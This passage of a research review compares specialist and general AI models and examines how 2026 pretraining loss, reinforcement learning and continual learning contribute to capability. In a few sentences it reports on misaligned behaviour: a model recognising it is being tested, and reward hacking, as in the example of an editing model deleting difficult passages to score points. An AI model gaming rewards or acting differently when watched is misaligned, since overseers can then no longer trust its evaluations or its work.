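The most recent comparisons are in medicine, and they also show how much the result depends on who writes the questions. OpenEvidence is a tool for doctors built on a language model trained on medical literature. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared it and a rival, UpToDate Expert AI, with general models. The study was later published in *Nature Medicine*, and EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives the published scores. On licensing questions, Google's Gemini scored 97.4% and OpenEvidence 89.6%. On realistic conversations, OpenAI's GPT scored 88.0% and OpenEvidence 62.6%. The general models also did better on real questions from doctors.

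*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Jean Feng, Vishal Patel and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. In the study, 149 American doctors compared pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty, without knowing which system had written each answer. Each system's score was the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +25 points, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about −2 each, and GPT‑5.5 −21. OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, completeness and both measures of sourcing.

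Each study took its real questions from users of the kind of system that did better in it. Feng and colleagues used 620 questions doctors had typed into OpenEvidence. They report that the earlier study took its questions from a hospital-type setting where staff used ChatGPT through an enterprise account, and that it had 12 doctors score each answer separately. Doctors may well ask the two tools different things, so each result could be right for the users whose questions were tested.

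The choice of questions can't fully explain OpenEvidence's lead, because it also led on 187 questions from HealthBench, a separate benchmark, though its margin on accuracy was smaller, at 14 points. Length also matters, because doctors tended to prefer the longer answer and GPT‑5.5 gave the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons. But OpenEvidence's answers were similar in length to Claude's and Gemini's, so length doesn't explain its lead over those two.

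More seriously, OpenEvidence supplied the questions and ran the survey. It emailed 12,000 doctors, but only 1.2% completed the evaluation, and about half of those were registered users of the tool. The tool still led among non-users, but by a smaller margin. The other study has critics too. One of the journal's reviewers wrote in the *Peer Review File* that its first version contained "fundamental flaws". Simon Spichak, who reported on the dispute for the medical publisher JMIR, notes a lack of independent evidence on whether either kind of tool improves patients' health.

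Even if OpenEvidence is better, the study compares finished products, so the advantage may not come from the model itself. The general models had web search but little instruction about what a doctor wants from an answer. Feng and colleagues attribute OpenEvidence's advantage to engineering and to customisation for a particular group of users, and it's impossible to tell from their results how much of that is in the model's weights.

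General models mostly do better when models are compared on their own, without the products built around them. *BRIDGE* (2025) tested 95 language models on text from clinical practice and found that most medical versions did worse than their general counterparts. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* reached a similar result but warns against concluding that medical fine-tuning doesn't work, since the models also differed in generation and training scale. A medical model built on last year's general model can do worse than this year's general model even if the fine-tuning improved it.

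Small specialised models still beat general ones on narrow tasks with fixed answers. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tested models on matching a medical term to its entry in a standard catalogue. General models were less accurate on average than models built for the task, and often invented entries. In *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals*, a model with 100 million weights, fine-tuned on one hospital's messages, sorted patients' requests better than two much larger models, one general and one medical. As the paper notes, the comparison was uneven because only the small model had seen the hospital's data. That data mattered because the sorting depended on the hospital's own administrative rules, which neither general nor medical training could have supplied.

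### Medical images and pulse signals

The comparisons so far involve text or code, which general models were trained on in enormous quantities. Specialised models should do better on scans and sensor readings, and researchers have compared them with general models of similar size on both.

*Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (Zhong, Jin et al., 2025) tested 18 models that handle images and text on 12 medical datasets, mostly comparing a general model with a medical version of similar size from the same family. It measured diagnosis with AUROC, on which guessing scores 50 and perfect separation of sick from healthy scores 100.

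Without adaptation, the medical models were about 4 points better at diagnosis, which could be chance, and 7 points better at answering questions about images, which was probably a real difference. The researchers then adapted the general models with little computation. For diagnosis, they froze the network and trained only a simple classifier on its output, as Sharif Razavian and colleagues had done in 2014. The adapted general models beat the unadapted medical models by 18 points at diagnosis and by 9 at answering questions. On chest X-rays, the general models' average rose from 50.4, no better than guessing, to 84.5, close to the best medical model.

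An adapted generalist has an obvious advantage over an unadapted specialist. Comparing the two is relevant to a hospital choosing between downloading a medical model and training a general one on its own scans, but it does not show which pretraining was better. Zhong and colleagues adapted both kinds of model to types of image that the specialists had not trained on. The generalists led by 5 or 6 points, though their lead at diagnosis could be due to chance. The main comparisons omit the case most favourable to specialists, in which both models are adapted in the same way on images of the specialist's own type.

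Specialisation can also make up for a model's smaller size. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma, a medical version of Google's general model Gemma 3, beat much larger general models on medical image tasks. The smallest version cost one five-hundredth as much to run as the most expensive model in the comparison. MedGemma scored only slightly lower than Gemma 3 on general benchmarks.

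Pulse signals are even less like anything on the web. A smartwatch shines light into the skin and records how much comes back as blood moves through, a technique called photoplethysmography (PPG). *Benchmarking Generalist and Specialist Time-Series Foundation Models for PPG-Based Health Assessment* (Kataria, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared models pretrained on PPG with general time-series models pretrained on sources such as weather, traffic and electricity data. It also included older or simpler methods trained from scratch on each task. All the pretrained models were fully fine-tuned.

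Of 23 evaluations, the PPG specialists won 10, the generalists 7.5 and the models trained from scratch 5.5, with ties split. One specialist, PulsePPG, won eight, so the specialists' lead depends heavily on a single model. On one dataset, its heart rate estimates had an average error of 5.9 beats per minute, against 9.0 for the best generalist. For HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, a small network trained from scratch did best by a slight margin.

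A specialised model's advantage appears to depend on how directly the waveform reflects what the model has to predict. With the pretrained weights frozen, a specialist was best on 8 of 11 evaluations of heart rate, breathing rate and blood oxygen, but on only about a quarter of the blood chemistry evaluations. More pretraining on the waveform will not help predict cholesterol if the waveform carries hardly any information about it.

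The study also makes a well-matched comparison between MOMENT, a general model, and a version trained with the same recipe from random weights on PPG data alone. At 40 million weights, the PPG version made smaller errors than MOMENT on several measures of the heart's electrical activity and pumping, but larger errors on HbA1c and cholesterol. In general, full fine-tuning reduced the specialists' advantage, as lightweight adaptation had for medical images.

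A second experiment started PPG pretraining from the weights of MOMENT, a general model. Early results were better than when training started from random weights, but the benefit faded as training continued. Kaiming He and colleagues had seen the same with object detectors. Surprisingly, MOMENT's weights improved early results even though its frozen features were no more useful for PPG than those of a random network. General pretraining may therefore help a network learn a new kind of data even when the network has learned nothing usable about that data beforehand.

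### Proteins, tables and robots

Specialised models have no serious general rival in protein structure prediction. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won the field's main competition in 2020 by a wide margin, using a network designed for the problem. It predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from its amino-acid sequence and from related sequences in other species. It learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over decades, plus its own predictions for other sequences. A chatbot can call AlphaFold to get a structure, so there is little reason to have it generate thousands of coordinates as text.

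The line between general and specialised models is harder to draw for tables of data. For years, the best method for a table of a few thousand rows was to train an ensemble of decision trees on that table alone. Pretraining seemed to have nothing to transfer, because the same numbers could be shoe sizes in one table and blood results in another. TabPFN, a transformer pretrained on millions of artificial tables, takes a new table as input and predicts the missing values by in-context learning. Its developers reported in 2025 that it beat carefully tuned tree ensembles on tables of up to 10,000 rows. TabPFN is specialised for tables but general across their subject matter. Kataria and colleagues even count it among their traditional baselines.

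TabPFN's success is consistent with the regression experiment by Raventós and colleagues, and it suggests that the variety in the training data has to suit the task. Millions of synthetic tables were more useful for TabPFN than data from the web would have been.

Robotics provides a direct test of pooling data, because robots differ between laboratories in arms, cameras and controls. In 2023, Google DeepMind and more than 20 other institutions pooled over a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot and trained models on part of the collection. For laboratories with little data, one of these models succeeded about 50% more often, on average, than the method each laboratory had developed for its own robot.

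But where one robot already had a large dataset, the pooled model did no better than a network of the same design trained on that robot alone. A much larger pooled model, with 55 billion weights, did better than both. The smaller pooled model probably lacked the capacity for so many robots, as in Kim's comparison of Atari models. But the larger one had also learned from images and text on the web, so it's unclear how much of its advantage came from size and how much from web pretraining. These models are old, and a comparison of pooled and single-robot training could come out differently with today's.

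### What favours a specialist

Specialised models do best when the data takes a very different form from what general models were trained on. PPG waveforms and protein coordinates are the clearest examples. But the specialists' advantage on unfamiliar data can be smaller than it looks. One general image model that could only guess at chest X-rays became competitive after a simple classifier was added on top.

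The amount of task data matters, as it did in the earlier experiments on language and vision. The pooled robot data helped laboratories that had little data of their own, but a specialist model trained on plenty of data could perform about as well as the general model. With a few thousand examples, fine-tuning sometimes lets a small model match a large one. For *AutoSDT*, Li, Moussa and colleagues (2025) collected 5,404 scientific programming tasks for under $3,000 and fine-tuned open models on them. Fine-tuning doubled the success rate of a model with 32 billion weights to 7.8%, level with GPT‑4o. A model with 7 billion weights seemed to get slightly worse, so the base model has to be good enough for the examples to help.

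Some task data is also private, and this advantage will not disappear with the next general model. The hospital's sorting rules, for example, are not on the web. But a general model could have used them if they had been in its prompt, and neither large model in that study was given them. The advantage therefore comes from having access to the private data, whether it is used in training or in the prompt.

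A specialised model stays useful for longer when its subject changes slowly, as catalogues of medical terms and the rules of a programming contest do. Financial markets change quickly, and *FinGPT* points out that BloombergGPT could soon go out of date and would be expensive to retrain. General models also keep improving, so a specialised model needs a lead large enough to last until its owner has recovered the cost of building it.

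That cost depends on how often people use the model. If a specialist costs F to build, and each use costs c_s compared with c_g for the generalist, it pays for itself after

n = F/(c_g − c_s)

uses. Suppose that F is $2,000 and the specialist saves two cents each time. It breaks even after 100,000 uses. A hospital that sorts 1,000 messages a day would get there in 100 days, but the video company, with perhaps 200 interviews a year, would need five centuries. If the specialist is also more accurate, it may be worth having much sooner.

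The company should therefore adapt a general model for editing, because its data is mostly text, it has only a few hundred examples, and the host's taste changes. It might still want a small specialised model to mark silences in the raw audio, because that task hardly ever changes and the model would run on every second of every recording.

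## How much of recent progress came from pretraining, and how much from reinforcement learning?

The general models o1 and o3, which did well in programming contests, had almost exactly the same pretraining loss as GPT‑4o, an ordinary chatbot from May 2024. Outsiders learned this only at the end of 2026, when OpenAI and then Anthropic published loss figures, which AI companies rarely share. With these figures, we can compare models with about equally good pretraining to see what later training added.

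### A flat line, then a steep fall

OpenAI's curve starts with GPT‑3.5, which had a loss of about 0.99 on the company's own code, and GPT‑4, from March 2023, which had about 0.91. The loss then hardly changed for almost three years. GPT‑4o had 0.904, and o3, released in April 2025, had 0.902. Mowshowitz reads the chart as showing that even GPT‑5.2, from December 2025, was little better than GPT‑4. The main exception was GPT‑4.5, a much larger model from February 2025, which had a loss of 0.876.

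The loss began to fall quickly with GPT‑5.3 in February 2026. By November, GPT‑6.2 Astra had reached 0.761 and an unreleased model 0.732. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the released models' losses and found that the loss fell by 0.022 per year before February 2026 and by 0.156 per year afterwards. At the earlier rate, getting from o3's loss to GPT‑6.2 Astra's would have taken more than six years.

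During the flat period, many people concluded that pretraining had stopped working. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, from December 2024, cites press reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all disappointed with their latest large training runs. It also cites a different explanation by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which said Anthropic had successfully trained a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, but used it to write training data for the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to judge Sonnet's answers. Large models are expensive to run, and Anthropic was charging $75 per million output tokens for its largest model and $15 for its mid-sized one. If SemiAnalysis is right, the flat line partly reflects which models companies chose to sell.

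Pachocki attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only in small part to automated research. He adds in the OpenAI post that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

Pretraining can improve without much larger training runs. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* ("Anthropic responds to OpenAI's 'AI speed limit' proposal") reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. For comparison, 10²⁶ operations is about 320 times the compute used to train GPT‑3 in 2020. Kaplan credits algorithmic progress for most of the growth in capability, though developers also use a great deal of compute for experiments and synthetic data. Recent gains in pretraining are therefore good evidence for general pretraining but weaker evidence for scale alone.

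### The same loss, very different scores

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December 2026 and compared both companies' losses with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic publishes its loss curve in a rare move and reveals three very strong internal models") lists the values:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
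|---|---|---|
| GPT‑4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT‑4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The losses are comparable only within each company, because OpenAI and Anthropic use different test data and units.

Like the Epoch Capabilities Index, Anthropic's version places models and benchmarks on one scale. Under Epoch AI's method, a model of capability C should score

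1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

on a benchmark of difficulty D, where a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A program finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Epoch AI then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT‑5 has 150. Twenty points is therefore the distance between a leading model of June 2024 and one of August 2025. The two indices can differ by several points. Claude Fable 5, for example, has 162.5 on Epoch AI's and 169.9 on Anthropic's.

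From GPT‑4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss fell by only 0.002. From Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet, the score rose by 10.5 points in eight months with no measurable change in loss. Better pretraining also raised the score. GPT‑4.5, which had no large-scale RL for reasoning, scored ten points higher than GPT‑4o and had a loss 0.028 lower.

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan as concluding that loss tends to put a lower limit on a model's capability but no upper limit. Du and colleagues found that models with equal loss do about equally well, but they tested models before any RL, so their finding does not conflict with Kaplan's conclusion.

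RL probably does not account for all 22 points. o1 and o3 write out long reasoning before they answer, so they use much more computation per question than GPT‑4o. RL trained them to use it well, but some of the gain comes from the extra computation itself. Mid-training may also have contributed, and if OpenAI measures loss before that phase, the table's figure for RL includes that contribution.

The index also favours the kind of work that RL improves most. Computers can check answers in mathematics and programming, so these subjects suit both benchmarks and rewards. OpenAI promoted GPT‑4.5 largely for its knowledge and natural conversation, which are harder to score. The video company might have preferred GPT‑4.5 to o3 for writing an introduction, regardless of their index scores.

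### Why the two contributions cannot be added

It is tempting to add the ten points from better pretraining to the 22 from RL and call the total 32. We could check that sum only with a fourth model, one with GPT‑4.5's pretraining and o3's RL:

| | GPT‑4o's pretraining | GPT‑4.5's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Without large-scale RL | 127 | 137 |
| With o3's RL | 149 | unknown |

If the fourth model scored 159, the two gains would add up exactly. If it scored 170 instead, the total gain would be 43 points, and the split would depend on which change came first. Improving GPT‑4o's pretraining first would credit 10 points to pretraining and 33 to RL. Adding RL first would credit 22 points to RL and 21 to pretraining. RL's share of the same improvement would be 77% in the first order and 51% in the second, and neither figure would be more correct.

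The closest real example is GPT‑5.5, released in April 2026. Mowshowitz's reading is that it had about the same loss as GPT‑4.5. Its Pro version scored 161.7 on Epoch AI's index, but OpenAI had spent another year improving its RL by then, so that score can't be used to fill the empty cell.

RL should work better on a better pretrained model, because it can only reward what the model does. A model that solves a problem once in ten attempts will soon get a reward, but one that solves it once in a million attempts has less than a 10% chance of succeeding even once in 100,000 attempts, and without a success there is nothing to reinforce.

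In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported applying RL to a pretrained model with 671 billion weights, without first showing it examples of reasoning. The model's score on AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. A model with 32 billion weights reached only 47.0% after similar training, but it scored 72.6% when DeepSeek instead fine-tuned it on solutions written by a large RL-trained model. The smaller model was evidently large enough to perform at this level, but RL on its own attempts did not get it there.

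In other cases, RL seems mostly to bring out habits that the model already had. Rulin Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that rewarding answers at random raised one Qwen mathematics model's score on a standard test by about 21 points, compared with 29 points for rewarding correct answers. Random rewards did little for models from other families, so the Qwen model's gain must have depended on something in its earlier training.

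This supports Pachocki's view that pretraining creates capabilities and RL draws them out. Yang Yue and colleagues tested the idea in 2025 by allowing models many attempts at each problem. If a model has probability p of solving a problem, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

so a model that succeeds only 2% of the time will almost certainly (99.4%) get the problem right at least once in 256 attempts. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but with enough attempts the original models solved more problems. In these experiments RL had made known solutions more reliable without finding many new ones, and had even lost a few.

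Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA got a different result that year by training a small model for much longer and on more varied problems. On some tasks, their model succeeded where the original model failed no matter how many attempts it made. RL can therefore add new abilities, at least in a small model, and a short training run is a poor test of whether it does.

Kaplan also reports that larger Claude models learn better behaviour from post-training. Anthropic post-trained four models of different sizes at around the same time and ran automated checks for misaligned, or unintended, behaviour, where lower scores are better. By 凤凰网's account, scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested.

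It is uncertain how much further improvements in pretraining will matter. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. This is a judgement that can't be confirmed from the published figures, because every improved OpenAI model since early 2026 has had both better pretraining and newer RL.

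### How far to trust the loss figures

OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, when it introduced GPT‑4o. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures do not correct for this. Suppose a file takes 1,000 tokens with the old tokenizer and 980 with the new one. At GPT‑4's average loss of 0.910 per token, its total loss on the file would be 910. An equally good model using the new tokenizer would have the same total, but an average of 910/980, or 0.929, per token. GPT‑4o's 0.904 would then be a 2.7% improvement, compared with 0.7% based on the published averages. There might therefore have been more progress than the flat line shows, but a tokenizer difference of this size could not produce the steep fall in 2026.

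One remedy is to report loss per byte of text, which does not depend on how a tokenizer splits the text. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggests this for future comparisons between companies.

The test set is small, as OpenAI acknowledges, so a difference such as 0.904 against 0.902 is hard to interpret. The small size matters less for a fall of 0.14, because every model predicts the same text and an unusually hard file affects all of them.

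Measuring loss only on code is a bigger problem. If OpenAI added more code to its training data in 2026, or more examples resembling its own codebase, loss on that codebase would fall even if the models became no better at anything else. Pachocki admits that loss on code is a poor measure of GPT‑2 and GPT‑3 because of what they were trained on. The same caution applies to comparing models from 2023 and 2026 if the mix of training data changed between them.

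Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who studies trends in AI, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely.

A result from Microsoft gives some independent support. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI‑2 Base model on the same data with the same tokenizer. The model scored 0.819, about the same as the pretrained version of OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 Sol, so two companies have now gone well below 0.9 on this test.

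Anthropic's curve is a better check because Anthropic used different data. It shows a much smaller acceleration. The loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, or about 0.027 a year. It fell from 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 to 0.225 for an internal model in November, or about 0.043 a year. The later decline was 1.6 times as fast, compared with seven times for OpenAI, and Anthropic's factor would be smaller without the unreleased model. Part of OpenAI's acceleration looks like catching up after three years of selling models with similar pretraining.

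Kaplan points out that small technical choices can also affect the loss. Developers can adjust the final stage of pretraining, or add other training objectives, in ways that make the loss worse without making the model worse after RL. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any token containing a Z, and since −log 0 is infinite, its average loss would be infinite. Nobody would train such a model except to get around a rule, but smaller versions of the problem could affect honest comparisons.

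### When did progress speed up?

If RL produced most of the gain while pretraining was flat, overall progress should have sped up when RL for reasoning became common. Epoch AI finds roughly this. The best score on its index has risen about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with about 6 a year for models that do not reason at length.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1‑preview, and says only that it "roughly coincides" with the rise of reasoning models. METR's separate measure, the length of tasks that models can complete, began growing 40% faster in October 2024. Fitting straight lines to scattered scores can easily misplace the date of a change by a few months, so the April date does not rule out RL as the cause.

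These measures are not fully independent, since both include a lot of programming. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. A benchmark of interview editing, if a good one existed, might show little change in 2024.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist looks at each company separately and finds that the 2024 acceleration came almost entirely from OpenAI's models. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor, about two, but only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale RL for reasoning, which the two companies adopted at different times, may have caused both accelerations. A general cause, such as cheaper chips or a change in benchmarks, would probably have affected both companies at once.

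This argument is stronger than one based on the industry's overall trend, but Anthropic's figures complicate it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, had already gained 7.6 points over its predecessor in February 2025. The loss of Anthropic's models also fell from 0.279 to 0.250 between that release and April 2026, so better pretraining may also have contributed to the later acceleration. Others credit coding agents that speed up Anthropic's research.

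At OpenAI in 2026, pretraining improved several times faster than before, but METR found no similar acceleration in capability scores, according to 凤凰网. The lower pretraining loss may reflect skill at predicting code more than general ability. Gains from RL may have slowed just as pretraining improved, which would keep the overall rate of progress steady. Better pretrained models may also need more RL development before their scores show the benefit. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing index scores for the pretrained versions of GPT‑5.2 and GPT‑6.2 Astra, both given the same modest fine-tuning.

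### Buying skills one at a time

The RL that raised these scores depends on environments that people have to build, and Patel and Amodei disagree about what to conclude from this work. Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, says RL now accounts for more than half of its training work. Chetan Rane, one of its product heads, said the share had probably been under a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). To teach a model to use banking websites, for example, trainers build copies that allow for almost every step a customer might take.

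Developers are paying to train these skills into models in advance. Patel takes this as a sign that models are not close to learning on the job as people do, since the spending would make little sense if they were.

Developers now pay doctors, lawyers and scientists to write questions and show their reasoning, and they train models on the results. Millidge compares this practice with expert systems, which were popular in the 1970s and 1980s. Engineers interviewed specialists and turned what they said into rules, such as which bacteria to suspect when a patient had certain symptoms. Some of the programs worked well in a narrow field, but the rules were expensive to write and maintain, and the programs failed on cases the rules did not cover. Millidge thinks some of the apparent progress in general learning is really the effect of paying for so many examples. He says the need for them suggests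 that today's models lack an essential part of how people learn.

The comparison with expert systems is weak in one respect. Engineers had to write an expert system's rules, and a rule about blood infections was no use in a program that configured computers. A neural network uses the same weights for both subjects, so examples from one can change how it handles the other. Researchers can measure whether that change is useful.

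Buying environments also makes economic sense even for a very good learner. If an environment costs a million dollars and the resulting skill reaches ten million users, it costs ten cents per user. It would be wasteful for ten million copies of a model to each learn Excel separately, however quickly they learned. Companies would probably train employees centrally too if they could copy the result into everyone's head. Patel accepts that this works for common tools, but he thinks people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company. For example, no developer will build an environment for the tastes of the video company's host.

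Amodei sees training on many RL environments as a repeat of the step from GPT‑1 to GPT‑2, with breadth again leading to generalisation. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic runs thousands of these environments, while GPT‑2 learned from eight million web pages. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because one environment can contain many problems. But people have to design each environment, whereas GPT‑2's web pages already existed. This breadth will therefore be slower and more expensive to get, unless models learn to build good environments themselves.

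The market Rane describes fits neither account perfectly. He says there is proof that RL generalises to some extent, but that it has "fundamental limitations". He also sees AI companies diverging, with some concentrating on coding and others on business customers. That would be odd if training on any broad set of tasks improved everything equally. But his company sells task-specific training, so it benefits if customers believe that each task needs separate training.

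### Does RL help with tasks it did not include?

In 2025, Tianzhe Chu and colleagues tested this on smaller open models, using a card game in which a player combines four cards with arithmetic to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. A model first fine-tuned on the basics solved 11.5% of the test problems. More fine-tuning on correct answers lowered that share to 3.4%, while RL raised it to 15.0%.

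They also trained a model to navigate using compass directions, then tested it on instructions such as "left" and "right". RL raised its accuracy per step from 80.8% to 91.8%, whereas more fine-tuning lowered it from 80.8% to 1.3%. RL transferred better in both experiments, but the new tasks were variations on the old ones, such as giving kings a different value, so the results don't show that RL transfers to unrelated tasks such as learning tax law.

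Maggie Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 open reasoning models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not transferred their gains to other fields. They then trained one 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone. It generalised well to other subjects when trained with RL, but often lost some of its general ability when fine-tuned on worked solutions. The existing models may therefore have failed to generalise partly because they were trained to copy solutions, as models also are when developers pay experts to write out their reasoning.

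Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues ran the experiment most relevant to this dispute, using 92,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. The model got better at mathematics, code and science after RL on other subjects, but it improved much at logic puzzles, simulation and tables only when trained on them directly. The researchers attribute the difference to pretraining, in which models see a great deal of mathematics, code and science and much less of the other three.

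If that explanation is right, Amodei's and Patel's views each hold for different tasks. RL on a broad range of tasks should help models with unfamiliar work when pretraining has already covered the subject well. Otherwise, developers will have to build an environment for that specific work. The explanation also gives another reason to expect pretraining and RL to support each other, because pretraining affects which skills RL can spread to new tasks. Frontier models in 2026 have had far broader RL than these small models, so they may generalise better, but their developers have not published equivalent experiments.

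RL can also spread bad habits. Kaplan warns that a careless reward in even one environment can strengthen misaligned behaviour and score-chasing, and 凤凰网 reports that some recent incidents involved faulty environments. An editing model might learn to earn points by deleting every difficult passage, since a shorter file has fewer places to make a mistake.

### The price of more RL

Even if RL transfers well, it may require too much computation to keep improving models at the present rate. In 2025, Ord used charts OpenAI had published for o1 to estimate how much extra RL improves capability. Raising the score on AIME from about 20% to 80% took either around 100 times as much computation per question or around 10,000 times as much computation for RL training.

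Ord combined this with earlier estimates that 1,000 times the computation per question improves performance about as much as 100 times the pretraining, which is roughly one step between GPT generations. RL needs twice as many factors of ten for the same gain, so on this estimate, a gain equal to one GPT generation takes about a million times as much RL.

Developers could make the first such increase in RL compute because they started with very little. Suppose pretraining uses an amount of compute P and RL uses a millionth of P. Multiplying RL compute by a million raises the total from about P to 2P. Another tenfold increase in RL raises the total to 11P, which is 5.5 times as much. xAI's chart for Grok 4, released in July 2025, showed RL using about as much compute as pretraining, so at least one company had already reached the point where further large increases in RL would greatly raise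 total compute.

Ord also explains why RL might be so inefficient. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token. In simple RL it may write 30,000 tokens and then learn only whether the answer was right, which is at most one bit of information. If it succeeds with probability p, the expected information is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is one bit when p is a half, 0.08 bits when p is 1% and 0.01 bits when p is 0.1%. Ord estimated that RL provides between a thousand and a million times less information per hour of training than pretraining does.

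What the bits describe matters as well as how many there are. Much of the information in a web page concerns which of several equivalent words the author chose. When a program written by the model fails, that single bit shows whether its whole approach worked, and no amount of pretraining text contains that information about the model's own attempt.

Ord's million-fold figure is also uncertain, because it depends on one company's charts, one early model and one contest. Devvrit Khatri and colleagues studied RL scaling more systematically in 2025, using over 400,000 hours of processor time. They found that performance followed an S-shaped curve, and that changes to the method altered both how quickly it rose and where it levelled off. They could predict the later part of a long run from its beginning. These results are encouraging for developers who can improve their methods, but running one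 method for longer eventually brings little further improvement.

Amodei says that RL performance rises in proportion to the logarithm of training time, on mathematics contests and many other tasks. Ord uses the same relationship. It means that each equal gain requires multiplying the training by the same factor, so further gains can become unaffordable even if the trend holds. Amodei and Ord differ mainly over how large that factor is and how much improved methods can reduce it.

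Ord's estimate also assumes a fixed pretrained model. Better pretraining raises p, so each attempt at a difficult problem provides more information and RL achieves more for the same money. This may partly explain why Anthropic's scores kept rising in 2026 even though most of its models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, the index rose by 9.5 points and the loss fell by 0.013.

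Even with such improvements, the video company would have little to train on. If the host only accepts or rejects the edit of each interview, 200 interviews a year provide at most 200 bits of feedback. English text carries roughly one bit per character, so he could give the model as much information in a two-line note explaining what was wrong.

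## How can a model keep learning after training, and how well does it work?

The video company's host could write a two-line note explaining what was wrong with an edit, but the note helps only if the model still has it when the next interview arrives. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey of the field, classifies methods by when the learning happens, where the system stores the result and what drives the update. The choice of storage matters most in practice. A system can keep the note in the model's input, save it in a file and fetch it later, or train the model's weights on it.

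### Keeping everything in the input

A model can learn from its input without changing its weights. This ability, called in-context learning, comes from training on varied data. Each layer of a transformer turns every token into two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The model uses the key to calculate how relevant the token is to later ones, and the value is the information it passes on to them. It stores both in a key-value cache (KV cache) so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole input for every new token. When the operator clears the cache, the model loses what it learned from the input.

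The cache grows in proportion to the input, and each token takes

bytes = 2 · layers · key-value heads · head size · bytes per number

Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of size 128. At two bytes per number, storing the keys and values takes about 0.33 megabytes per token. A million tokens would take 328 gigabytes, more than twice the 140 gigabytes of the weights, although this model accepts only 128,000 tokens.

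In *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era*, O'Neill and Partridge (2026) argue from this growth that lasting knowledge has to move into the weights. Both work at Baseten, which sells services for running and training customised models. How much memory each token adds depends on the model's design. DeepSeek‑V3 compresses a token's keys and values into 576 numbers in each of its 61 layers, which takes about 70 kilobytes. A million tokens would therefore take 70 gigabytes, roughly a tenth of the space its weights need. This gives some support to Amodei's view that long inputs are an engineering problem.

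A model that accepts a long input may not use it well. In *ATLAS*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to about a million tokens. They compared each model's average score up to 128,000 tokens with its average up to a million. Half of the second average comes from inputs longer than about 500,000 tokens. On average, the overall score was 24.3% lower over the longer range. The drop was 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 60.5% for GLM‑4.7 without reasoning.

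The losses varied greatly by ability:

| Model and ability | Average up to 128,000 tokens | Average up to 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT‑5.2, finding one of several similar items | 88.2 | 47.3 |
| GPT‑5.2, finding the passages that answer a question | 74.9 | 30.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, finding one of several similar items | 85.0 | 49.7 |

Yet over the full range, both models scored about 98 out of 100 on in-context learning, a test in which a model reads a large block of labelled examples and then labels a new example. So the video company's model could learn from a year of past cuts that the host likes short pauses, and still miss the one message in which he asked to keep a long one.

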